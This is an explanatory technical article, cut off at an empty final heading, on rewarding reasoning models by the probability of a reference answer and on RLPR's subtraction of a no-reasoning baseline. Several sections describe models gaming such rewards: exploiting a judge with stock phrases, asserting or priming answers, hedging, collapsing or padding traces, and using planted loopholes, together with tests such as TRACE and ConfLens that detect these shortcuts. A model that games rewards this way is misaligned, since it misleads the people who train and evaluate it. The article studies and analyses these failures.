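# Subtracting a baseline from answer-probability rewards for reasoning models

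## How a model is rewarded by the probability of a known answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it states an answer. Developers train such models mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answer against a stored correct one and training makes successful attempts more likely. For many questions, nobody can write a program that checks answers reliably. Newer methods instead reward the model by the probability it gives to the stored answer after its own reasoning. This reward also depends on things other than the reasoning, such as the question and the wording of the stored answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct for that by subtracting a baseline, which is the score the same model gives the same answer with no reasoning.

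### Learning from a checker

The ordinary method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the term. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the method now underpins most open reasoning models.

In each round of training, the language model receives a question $x$, writes a trace $z$, and then writes an answer $y$. The model is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each response, including both trace and answer, is a rollout, and the policy samples a group of rollouts, commonly eight, for the same question. A checker compares each $y$ with the reference answer $y^*$, the correct answer stored with the question, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trace affects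 the reward only through the answer that follows it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable.

The reward therefore depends heavily on the checker. In mathematics, the checker is usually a set of hand-written rules that extracts the final answer and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. An answer that such rules accept is almost always right, but their rejections are much less reliable. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematics problems and found precision above 99%, but the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct responses on average. The rules can fail, for instance, to match "3 hours" with a reference of "180 minutes". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a checker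 that rejected 0.028672 because the reference was written as the equal fraction 448/15625.

Rule-based checkers make more mistakes when answers contain words, because a phrase or sentence has too many acceptable paraphrases for any list of rules to cover. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, re-examined 226,000 mathematics responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. The most common cause of these errors was natural language in either the response or the reference. On a general-science dataset, one of the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested recognised only 47% of correct responses. Yu and colleagues had people label responses to 50 general-domain questions. A rule-based checker scored 0.61 at separating the right responses from the wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

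One fix is to have a second language model judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. It handles paraphrase better, but it uses memory and computing time during training, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge wrongly accepted stock opening phrases as correct answers. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

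### Replacing the sampled answer

The probability-based reward avoids comparing two answers. RLPR computes it this way, and VeriFree does so with small differences. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed VeriFree at about the same time as RLPR.

The policy writes its trace as before. The training program then replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer and runs the model once over the question, trace and reference answer. Because a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token at every position, this single run gives the probability of each token of the reference answer, given the question, the trace and the earlier tokens of the reference answer. The program combines these probabilities into one score.

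Yu and colleagues give an example with two reasoning traces for a question about how to order some options. One trace wrongly puts option A before option B, and after that trace, the probability of the reference answer drops at just the token where the order matters.

Where the trace is cut matters, because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on what follows them. The end of the trace and the start of the reference answer can merge into tokens that the policy would never have produced, and the score is then computed on those tokens. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the trace one character early, just before the bracket that closes the answer tag.

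### Product, mean and logarithm

Call the probabilities of the reference answer's $n$ tokens $p_1, \dots, p_n$. There are three main ways to turn them into a reward $r$.

VeriFree multiplies them:

$$r = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and the product is the probability that the policy would write exactly the reference answer after this trace. RLPR averages them instead, which gives the mean token probability:

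$$r = \frac{1}{n}\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)$$

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compare both with the log-probability, $r = \log p_1 + \dots + \log p_n$. This is the quantity that a language model's original training on text already maximises, and it is simply the logarithm of VeriFree's reward. (They also test a version that divides it by $n$.)

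Yu and colleagues argue for the mean with a small example. Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) after one trace and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) after another. Only the first token's probability differs, and it is low in both cases, as could easily happen if the reference answer uses a less common synonym. Their formula for the product actually takes its $n$-th root, so the root has its own row here.

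| Reward | (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) | (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 0.0252 |
| Cube root of the product | 0.185 | 0.316 | 0.131 |
| Mean | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.013 |
| Log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 | 1.61 |

The product rises fivefold and the mean by about 2.5%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the product is far too sensitive to minor variation and that the mean is steadier.

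The three forms differ more as answers get longer. If every token of a 100-token answer has probability 0.9, the mean is still 0.9, but the product is about 0.00003 and the log-probability is about −10.5. A reward that is practically zero for every trace provides almost no training signal, which is why Kwiatkowski and colleagues expected the product to fail on long answers. The conference version of the VeriFree paper (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training only on questions whose reference answers have fewer than seven tokens.

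### From a reward to an update

A reward changes the model through the policy gradient. For a reward $r$ that depends on the rollout, the average reward $J$ rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that would make this rollout more likely, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rollouts sampled from the policy. The update pushes the policy towards each sampled rollout in proportion to its reward.

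Used raw, this is a noisy recipe. If all rewards are positive, training pushes towards every rollout it samples, bad ones included, only less hard. Practitioners therefore replace $r$ by a group-relative advantage $A_i$, which measures how much better rollout $i$ did than the others in its group of $G$. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the group's mean reward, $\bar{r}$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$:

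$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, compares each rollout with the mean of the other rollouts and does not divide:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If a checker accepts one of eight rollouts, the successful rollout gets an advantage of about 2.65 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. If it accepts four of the eight, each success gets 1 under GRPO and about 0.57 under RLOO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, points out. If all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero under both formulas, so the model learns nothing from the group.

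Such ties are common with a checker, but a probability-based reward almost never produces an exact one. Eight rollouts that score between 0.900 and 0.901 can receive the same GRPO advantages as eight that range from 0.1 to 0.9, because dividing by their standard deviation rescales any spread to the same size. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues discard questions whose rewards vary too little, using a threshold that changes during training.

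The same stretching changes how one should read the three-token example. Under GRPO, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by one positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. Suppose the example also has a third rollout, after which the first token has probability 0.9 and the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The gap between the two weak traces is then 4.5% of the distance from the worst rollout to the best under both the mean and the plain product, since both are linear in $p_1$ when the other probabilities are fixed. It is 20% under the cube root and 36% under the logarithm. So the oversensitivity that Yu and colleagues describe is real for the root in their formula and for the log-probability, but in this example GRPO would treat the plain product and the mean identically.

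The plain product has a different weakness when several tokens vary. A better trace might raise the second token's probability from 0.2 to 0.7 while the first stays at 0.01. Against the same strong third rollout, that improvement covers 36% of the range under the mean but less than 1% under the product. One improbable token, perhaps an unlucky word choice in the reference, can remove almost all the credit for improving the others.

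### What the product has in common with a checker

For all that, the product has a justification that the other two lack. Fix a trace $z$, let the policy sample an answer $y$, and let a strict checker pay 1 only if $y$ is identical to $y^*$. Write $\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}$ for that payment. Its average over sampled answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

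Only the term for $y^*$ is nonzero, and it equals VeriFree's reward. If the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time after a given trace, the strict checker gives a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two methods therefore have the same objective and the same average gradient, and that VeriFree's gradient estimate varies no more than the checker's, because it removes the randomness from sampling an answer.

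The reward now depends on the parameters itself, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part of the gradient makes a good trace more likely, and the second trains the policy directly to write the reference answer after that trace, more strongly when the answer is already more probable. In practice, Zhou and colleagues multiply the first part by the RLOO advantage and the second by the plain reward. RLPR treats the reward as a constant, so its published gradient has no second part. It applies the reward to the whole sampled response, including the policy's own answer, which the reward calculation discards.

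The equality holds for a checker that requires an exact match, but a good checker also accepts equivalent answers. Zhou and colleagues note that "8/5", "1.6" and the same fraction in typesetting code are all correct. Suppose the reference is "8/5", and a flawless trace leaves the policy 90% likely to write "1.6" and 5% likely to write "8/5". A checker that accepts equivalent numbers would give an average reward of at least 0.95, while VeriFree gives 0.05. These methods were meant to avoid the problem of exact matching, but it remains in the form of a low probability instead of a rejection. Using the mean token probability reduces the problem but loses the link to correctness. The mean equals the share of tokens the policy would get right, on average, if it guessed each one after seeing all the earlier reference tokens. A policy can do well at that without being able to produce the answer.

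In RLPR's three-token example, the first trace scores 0.537, and nearly all of that comes from the second and third tokens, whose probabilities are the same after both traces. Both traces may have contained the step that makes those tokens likely. Or the tokens may be the predictable end of a phrase, or a unit mentioned in the question, and would be just as likely without any reasoning. Yu and colleagues write the influences on the reward as a sum, $U_r = U_z + U_{\text{others}}$, where $U_z$ is the effect of the trace and $U_{\text{others}}$ is the effect of the question, the reference answer and anything else. The model's run over the sequence gives only the total, so they subtract the no-reasoning score to try to estimate how much of it is due to the trace.

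## How answer likelihood can rise without better reasoning

Yu and colleagues call the quantity they subtract a bias, a word that covers two separate problems. First, reference answers to different questions can differ in probability regardless of the reasoning. If the reference answer is "yes", its probability may be 0.7 after almost any trace, while an oddly worded reference may never exceed 0.3, even after a flawless trace. Second, among rollouts of the same question, one trace can raise the probability more than another without containing better reasoning.

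In their decomposition, the first problem belongs to $U_{\text{others}}$ and the second to $U_z$, the effect of the trace. A trace that raises the answer's probability by a trick raises $U_z$ just as a sound derivation does, so even a perfect estimate of $U_z$ would not solve the second problem.

The sum is also only an approximation, because its two parts interact. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 before any reasoning, the best trace can add only 0.2. If it starts at 0.1, an equally good trace might add 0.8.

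### Short, common and guessable answers

Researchers ran into the first problem earlier, when they tested language models on multiple-choice questions by picking the most probable option. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its name. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. In one test question, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, leaving so little for the rarer phrase that a wrong option such as "puddle" can win.

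Their correction divides by the probability of the same answer without the question:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral string such as "? the answer is:". The logarithm of the ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable the question makes the answer. RLPR applies the same idea to the reasoning trace. It keeps the question in both scores and omits the trace from the baseline.

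The PMI correction often helps a lot. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. The corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on model size. But on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, the largest model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers there, so a high prior probability is evidence that an answer is correct, and dividing by the prior removes that evidence.

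A guessable answer can score well on its prior probability alone. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters got 58.5% right with the question and 62.2% without it. Without the question, the model gave the same answer every time, and that answer was the more common one.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the question doesn't add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an idea. It ranks options by how probable each one makes the question, so an answer that suits many questions gets an artificially low score. They found that this correction generally lowers accuracy for models that do better when the prompt lists the options. RLPR's baseline is open to a similar doubt, since a high no-reasoning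 score can mean either that the answer is easy to guess or that the model can already solve the problem.

One experiment by Holtzman and colleagues bears directly on training. COPA is a test in which a model chooses between two causes or two effects of an event. They turned its questions round, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each of two contexts instead of two sentences after one context. Raw, length-averaged and corrected scores then gave identical accuracies at all eight model sizes, because these methods can disagree only when the scored text differs. (Holtzman and colleagues also read this experiment as evidence that competition between wordings had held the raw score back. Their figures make that less clear: raw accuracy rose at four model sizes, fell at three and stayed the same at one.)

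In a group of eight rollouts, the reference answer stays fixed and only the traces differ. The answer's prior probability is therefore the same for all eight, and subtracting it doesn't change their ranking, so correcting for guessable answers doesn't help separate a sound trace from a lucky one.

### Traces that score well for other reasons

Before it is used for training, the reward ranks responses to the same question fairly well. Yu and colleagues tested this against human labels, ranking the responses to each question separately so that differences between questions did not affect the scores. On general-domain questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a language model trained as a verifier scored 0.69. The mean token probability did at least 20% better than the trained verifier. However, the labels concern only the final answer, and a correct answer can follow bad reasoning.

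Yu and colleagues also checked for a simple warning sign, a correlation between reward and response length. The correlation averaged −0.06 and was statistically significant on 8% of questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with eight responses per question, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant. The test could therefore have missed a moderate effect.

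Both checks used responses from a third-party model that had not been trained with a probability-based reward. Training on $r$ makes whatever raises $r$ more common, including habits that were rare in the first sample. This can cause likelihood inflation, in which the rewarded likelihood rises but the answers don't improve. A trace can produce it in at least four ways, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

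### Asserting the answer or priming its wording

Suppose a question asks how many handshakes take place if twelve people each shake hands once with everyone else. The reference answer is 66. One trace multiplies 12 by 11 and halves the result, but ends with a doubt about whether some pairs were counted twice. After that trace, the model assigns "66" a probability of 0.85. Another trace consists only of the sentence "The answer is obviously 66". The probability after it is 0.98, so it earns a higher reward without any reasoning.

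The policy isn't given the reference answer, so without better reasoning it can only state an answer that it recalls, copies from the prompt or guesses. A checker has much the same weakness, since it also accepts a lucky guess. A probability-based reward, however, also gives a lucky guess more credit when it is stated confidently.

Likelihood rewards could, in principle, teach a model to assert conclusions instead of reasoning towards them. One observation from training is suggestive. In *NOVER*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained models on a reward computed from the reference answer's perplexity, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. Another language model classified the traces during training, and the share that simply stated facts or conclusions from memory rose notably. But Liu, Qi and colleagues also rewarded short traces, and they interpreted the change as a gain in efficiency.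 The experiment can't distinguish such a gain from a drift towards assertion.

A trace can also raise the answer's likelihood by priming its wording. If the reference answer is "twenty-five percent", its tokens might be "twenty", "-five" and "percent". After a correct trace ending in "so the share is 0.25", the three tokens get probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.90. After an incorrect trace ending in "so the share is twenty percent", they get 0.90, 0.02 and 0.95. RLPR uses the mean token probability as its reward, so it scores the incorrect trace higher, at 0.62 against 0.60. The product of the probabilities ranks the traces correctly here, at 0.038 for the correct one and 0.017 for the incorrect one, but it would also give a much higher reward to a trace that happened to end in the reference's exact words.

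Different wordings of the same answer still compete for probability within a single question. The prior probability of "twenty-five percent" is the same for every rollout, but each trace can shift probability between that phrase and "0.25".

A prompt can make the wording of the answer options more probable without helping a model choose correctly among them. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three multiple-choice datasets and found that listing the options in the prompt greatly increased the total probability the models assigned to them. However, accuracy fell substantially for two of the models, OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie.

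This route, too, is possible in principle during training, and at least one team has raised a version of it. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) combine a log-probability reward with a second signal for each token of the trace. This signal measures how much more probability the policy assigns to the token with the correct answer in its prompt than a frozen copy of the initial model assigns without the answer. They warn, as a limitation, that the signal may partly follow vocabulary, formatting or cues that reveal the answer. The warning does not extend to the reward for the whole response, and they report no observed case.

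### Hedging between candidates

A trace can also end without settling on one answer, for example by narrowing it down to 18 or 24 and concluding "it must be one of these". Whether this hedging is advantageous depends on the form of the reward.

In the table, the policy assigns a probability of 0.98 to the chosen number and 0.02 to the other after a committed trace. After a hedging trace, it splits the probability according to its own odds for the two numbers. The averages are taken over many such questions, assuming those odds are accurate. Each answer is a single token, so the average probability of the correct answer also equals the share of sampled answers that are correct.

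| Odds between the candidates | Trace | Average probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | commits to one | 0.50 | −1.97 |
| 50 : 50 | hedges | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70 : 30 | commits to the likelier | 0.69 | −1.19 |
| 70 : 30 | hedges | 0.58 | −0.61 |

With a plain probability reward, hedging gains nothing when two candidate answers are equally likely and lowers the expected reward when one is likelier. With a log-probability reward, hedging raises the expected reward in both cases, because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. At 70:30 odds, it does so even though the share of correct sampled answers drops from 69% to 58%. RLPR's mean behaves like the plain probability here, since the two are the same for a single token.

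Hedging under likelihood rewards is also a possibility in principle, since the argument for it is arithmetic. Liu and colleagues did see a model learn to offer rough ideas instead of precise answers, but in a comparison run where a lenient language-model judge gave the reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the test questions fell from 20.7% before training to 3.8% at the end.

### Cutting the trace, or padding it

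Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, and the policy gives "Jupiter" a probability of 0.85 with no reasoning. A long trace that digresses to Mercury lowers that probability to 0.6. A trace containing only the word "Astronomy" leaves it at 0.85 and gets the higher reward. Over many questions, this difference in reward teaches the policy to write almost nothing, as has been observed.

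When Liu and colleagues trained with only the perplexity reward and a reward for correct formatting, some runs ended in trace collapse, where the traces shrank to a minimum, such as a keyword naming the problem's academic discipline. Other runs produced overlong, garbled text that broke the required format.

Rewarding a shorter trace is sometimes justified, because reasoning can make answers worse early in training. When Liu and colleagues prompted an untrained 7-billion-parameter model to reason step by step, its accuracy on a translation task fell from 19.3% to 1.6%. Cutting such a trace improves the answer as well as the score, but it also removes the reasoning that training was supposed to improve.

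Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to a mismatch between the policy and the model that scored its traces, which had not kept up with the policy's changes. Their formula suggests a further cause for the overlong runs. Write $\ell$ for the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens and $|z|$ for the number of tokens in the trace. For any non-empty trace, the perplexity they use is

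$$P = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\ell}{1 + \log |z|}\right)$$

and a lower $P$ earns a better rank in the group. They added the denominator to offset a length bias in perplexity, but it also makes $P$ fall as the trace grows, even if the answer becomes no more probable. With $\ell = -1$, a trace of 10 tokens gives 1.35 and a trace of 1,000 tokens gives 1.13. The long trace would still win with $\ell = -2$, at 1.29, although the answer is then much less probable. Padding therefore pays under this particular reward. If the collapsed runs used the same formula, their traces shrank in spite of it.

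To stop both failures, Liu and colleagues regularly updated the scoring model towards the policy, gave no perplexity reward to badly formatted responses, and added a bonus for traces that scored better on perplexity than longer ones. They report stable training for more than 200,000 steps with all three changes. Because the bonus acts directly on length, this stability doesn't show that the perplexity reward had become safe by itself.

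### Testing for an answer that comes too early

If a model already had its answer before writing a reasoning trace, cutting the trace short should make little difference to the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) builds a test called TRACE on this idea. The test cuts a trace at a series of points, forces the model to answer at each one, and averages the reward over several sampled answers. This average is plotted against the share of the trace used. It rises earlier when the model takes a shortcut than when it works through the problem, so the area under the curve is larger. TRACE flags a response as suspect if its area exceeds the average for the model before training.

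Wang and colleagues planted loopholes so that they would have known cases of shortcuts to detect. In one mathematics setting, they put the correct answer in front of each question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. The trained models used these loopholes while writing traces that looked like ordinary reasoning. A response counted as a shortcut if, for instance, the model no longer answered correctly when the planted number was wrong.

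TRACE detected cheating better than a large language model that read the traces for signs of it. On mathematics problems with planted answers, TRACE reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of nearly 1.0, while the language model levelled off near 0.7. On programming tasks, the scores were about 0.6 and below 0.1. So a trace can look fine to a reader and still contribute little to the answer, at least for these models, which were trained on a correctness reward with built-in loopholes.

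In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the repeated sampling with a measure of confidence called ConfLens. After each reasoning step, it measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are at the point where the answer would begin. It needs neither a checker nor the correct answer. They repeat the disguised-number setting and add two of their own, one with a prompt in which a "Stanford professor" suggests the answer and one with a checker that accepts any multiple of five. The F1 scores below are for mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model.

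| Method | Professor's hint | Disguised number | Faulty checker | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the trace | 0.641 | 0.622 | 0.602 | 0.18 |
| TRACE | 0.658 | 0.902 | 0.908 | 3.82 |
| ConfLens | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.906 | 0.35 |

ConfLens is clearly better only with the professor's hint, and otherwise matches TRACE at about a tenth of the time.

As one alternative, Zhang and colleagues tracked the log-probability of the correct answer after each step, which is the log-probability reward computed on a growing piece of the trace. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it separated shortcuts from honest solutions with a score of 0.947 in the disguised-number setting and 0.100 with the faulty checker. The second score is low because those shortcuts led to multiples of five and away from the correct answer. A likelihood reward favours only shortcuts that lead towards the reference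 answer, so the first score is probably the better guide for such rewards. The value measured before any of the trace is the no-reasoning score that RLPR subtracts.

These tests suit cases where the trace asserts the answer without deriving it. A trace that primes the answer's wording in its last sentence would produce a late rise, as a real derivation would. If the trace has collapsed, there is nothing to cut, and Wang and colleagues had to leave out one small programming model because its shortcut skipped the trace altogether. An early rise is also ambiguous, because a model that has become better at a kind of problem may settle on the answer sooner.

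### The answer that the reward ignores

So far the trouble has been in the trace. But RLPR also reinforces the policy's own answer without scoring it.

Suppose that after a good trace on the handshake question, the policy gives the correct answer, "66", a probability of 60% and "60" a probability of 40%. The reward is the probability of "66", so it is 0.6 whichever answer the policy writes. If 0.6 is above the group's average, the update makes the whole response more probable, including the wrong answer in the 40% of cases where the policy writes "60". The published update in *NOVER* has the same property.

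This is less damaging than it sounds. Given the trace, the advantage $A$ doesn't depend on the sampled answer, so the average push on the answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] = A\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. In the example, a sampled "66" moves the log-odds in its own favour by 0.4 units and a sampled "60" moves them back by 0.6, and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4 \times 0.6$. The wrong answers add noise without a consistent direction. The cancellation is exact only on average and for the first update on a fresh batch. Yu and colleagues make four updates per batch and limit how far each token's probability can move, so a small net push may remain.

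By the same equation, RLPR does not consistently raise the correct answer's probability directly either. Unlike VeriFree, it therefore has to rely on better reasoning traces to get better answers.

The trace's probability moves in a consistent direction, so the cancellation doesn't apply to it. In the percentage example, the mean gave the incorrect trace a reward of 0.62, although the policy would write "twenty-five percent" after it less than 2% of the time. If the other rollouts in the group score lower, the update reinforces the faulty reasoning, even though nearly every answer sampled after it is wrong.

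## What subtracting the no-reasoning score changes in the update

To get the no-reasoning baseline $b$, Yu and colleagues run the policy over the question followed directly by the reference answer, with no trace in between. They average the probabilities of the answer's tokens just as they do for $r$. Since $b$ depends only on the question, the reference answer and the current policy, one extra run per question is enough for all eight rollouts. The debiased reward is the difference, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

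$$\hat r = \operatorname{clip}(r - b,\ 0,\ 1) = \max(0,\ r - b)$$

The second form is equivalent because $r$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1. Their difference never exceeds 1, so only the lower limit can change the result.

Yu and colleagues justify the subtraction by treating $b$ as containing only $U_{\text{others}}$, the influences other than the trace, so the difference should measure how much the trace improved the answer's probability. The limits are meant to keep the reward in a convenient numeric range. Yu and colleagues report that the step stabilised training and that leaving it out lowered scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points on two benchmarks.

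For a single trace, $\hat r$ is more informative than $r$. In the earlier three-token example, suppose the policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 without any reasoning. Then $b$ is 0.537, and the two traces that scored 0.537 and 0.550 now score 0 and 0.013, because they no longer get credit for the two predictable tokens. But training uses a reward only through the advantage, and most of this correction does not reach the advantage.

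### A number that all rollouts share

Yu and colleagues don't make the argument that follows, but it needs only their formula and a standard fact about policy gradients. Leave the limit at zero aside for a moment and use $r - b$ as the reward. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)\big]$$

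The last expectation is zero because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, which is also why the pushes on RLPR's sampled answers cancelled. The factor $b$ can move outside the expectation only because it doesn't depend on which response the policy sampled. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses the same identity to show that RLOO is unbiased, since the mean of the other rollouts' rewards is independent of the rollout it is compared with.

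So the subtraction by itself leaves the average direction of training unchanged. It could still make individual updates less noisy, which is the usual reason for subtracting a baseline. With GRPO or RLOO, however, even that benefit vanishes, because these methods subtract a group mean and the mean contains $b$ too:

$$(r_i - b) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - b) = r_i - \bar r$$

The subtraction doesn't change the group's standard deviation either, so the advantages are identical on every batch, not just on average. Two GRPO runs with the same random seed, one with the subtraction and one without, would produce the same model apart from rounding.

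This property is well known for group-relative methods. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), which replaces GRPO's standardised rewards with a softmax over the group, notes that its advantage also stays the same when every reward shifts by a constant. Yu and colleagues remark that dividing by the length of the reference answer is redundant under GRPO, though it could be crucial for REINFORCE++, which has no group normalisation. All rollouts share that length, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Yu and colleagues don't apply the same reasoning to $b$, which all rollouts also share.

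GRPO's update can be biased, and subtracting $b$ does not change that bias. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses models that predict the probability of a random yes/no outcome. It shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation biases the advantage in a way that depends on the policy, while RLOO's advantage has no such bias.

Subtracting $b$ is meant to remove the difference in reward level between a question whose reference answer is an easy "yes" and one whose reference answer is oddly worded. Under a group-relative method, this difference doesn't affect the update, because subtracting the group mean centres the rewards for each question on zero whether or not $b$ was subtracted first.

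### The limit at zero

The argument fails when the reward is clipped at zero, because $\max(0, r-b)$ does not equal $r-b$ for rollouts that score below $b$. A group of four rollouts with rewards of 0.30, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70 shows the effect of raising the baseline.

| Baseline | Debiased rewards | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (raw) 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 | −1.04, −0.72, 0.24, 1.53 | −0.22, −0.15, 0.05, 0.32 |
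| 0.20 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 | −1.04, −0.72, 0.24, 1.53 | −0.22, −0.15, 0.05, 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0, 0, 0.10, 0.30 | −0.82, −0.82, 0, 1.63 | −0.13, −0.13, 0, 0.27 |
| 0.69 | 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.003, −0.003, −0.003, 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With a baseline of 0.20, every trace scores above the baseline, so the update doesn't change. At 0.40, the two weakest traces get the same reward, although one was better than the other, and the third is no longer slightly reinforced. At 0.80, all four traces make the answer less likely than no reasoning does, and the policy learns nothing from the question.

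The strangest result is in the row for 0.69, where one trace beats the baseline by 0.01. GRPO gives that trace the largest advantage possible in a group of four, the same as if a checker had accepted it and rejected the other three. RLOO gives it 0.01. The gap may well be noise, but GRPO gives it the same advantage as it would give a gap of 0.3.

Some evidence suggests that such stretching does harm. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a learned reward model, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the outputs. Removing it made little difference where rewards were sparse and free of noise. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more extreme case in language-model agents that received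 an extra reward for prediction at every step. GRPO's normalisation cancelled the small coefficient on that reward, and the experimenters measured positive and negative advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. Advantages that large were possible because their code pooled up to 200 steps in one group, whereas the magnitude cannot exceed about 2.65 in a group of eight rollouts.

The limit also changes the training objective from the policy's average score to the average amount by which its traces beat the baseline, with no penalty for falling short. Training can therefore favour reasoning with more variable scores, even if the average score is lower. With a baseline of 0.40, a way of reasoning that always scores 0.50 earns an average debiased reward of 0.10. One that scores 0.10 or 0.80 with equal chance earns 0.20, although its average score is only 0.45.

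Because the debiased reward cannot fall below zero, it can favor guessing over hedging. With two equally likely candidates, a plain probability reward gives hedging and committing the same average reward. Suppose the policy without reasoning also splits its probability evenly, so that $b$ is 0.50. A hedging trace then earns a debiased reward of 0, while a committed trace earns 0.48 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average.

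It can also remove an incentive to stop reasoning. In the "Jupiter" example, the single word "Astronomy" earned a raw reward of 0.85, while a long digression earned 0.6. With $b$ at 0.85 and the limit in place, both traces earn 0, so training on this question no longer pushes the policy to shorten its traces. Without the limit, subtracting 0.85 from both rewards would leave the difference between them unchanged. But if "Astronomy" raises the probability even slightly, to 0.86, it becomes the only trace in its group with a positive reward, and GRPO again gives it a full-size advantage.

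More generally, with the limit, a trace that lowers the answer's probability by 0.01 gets the same reward as one that lowers it by 0.6. Early in training, when step-by-step reasoning can make a model's answers much worse, this could leave many groups without any signal on the questions where the policy most needs to reason better. Yu and colleagues don't report how often a rollout scores below its baseline, so it's unclear how often this happens.

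### The filter on reward spread

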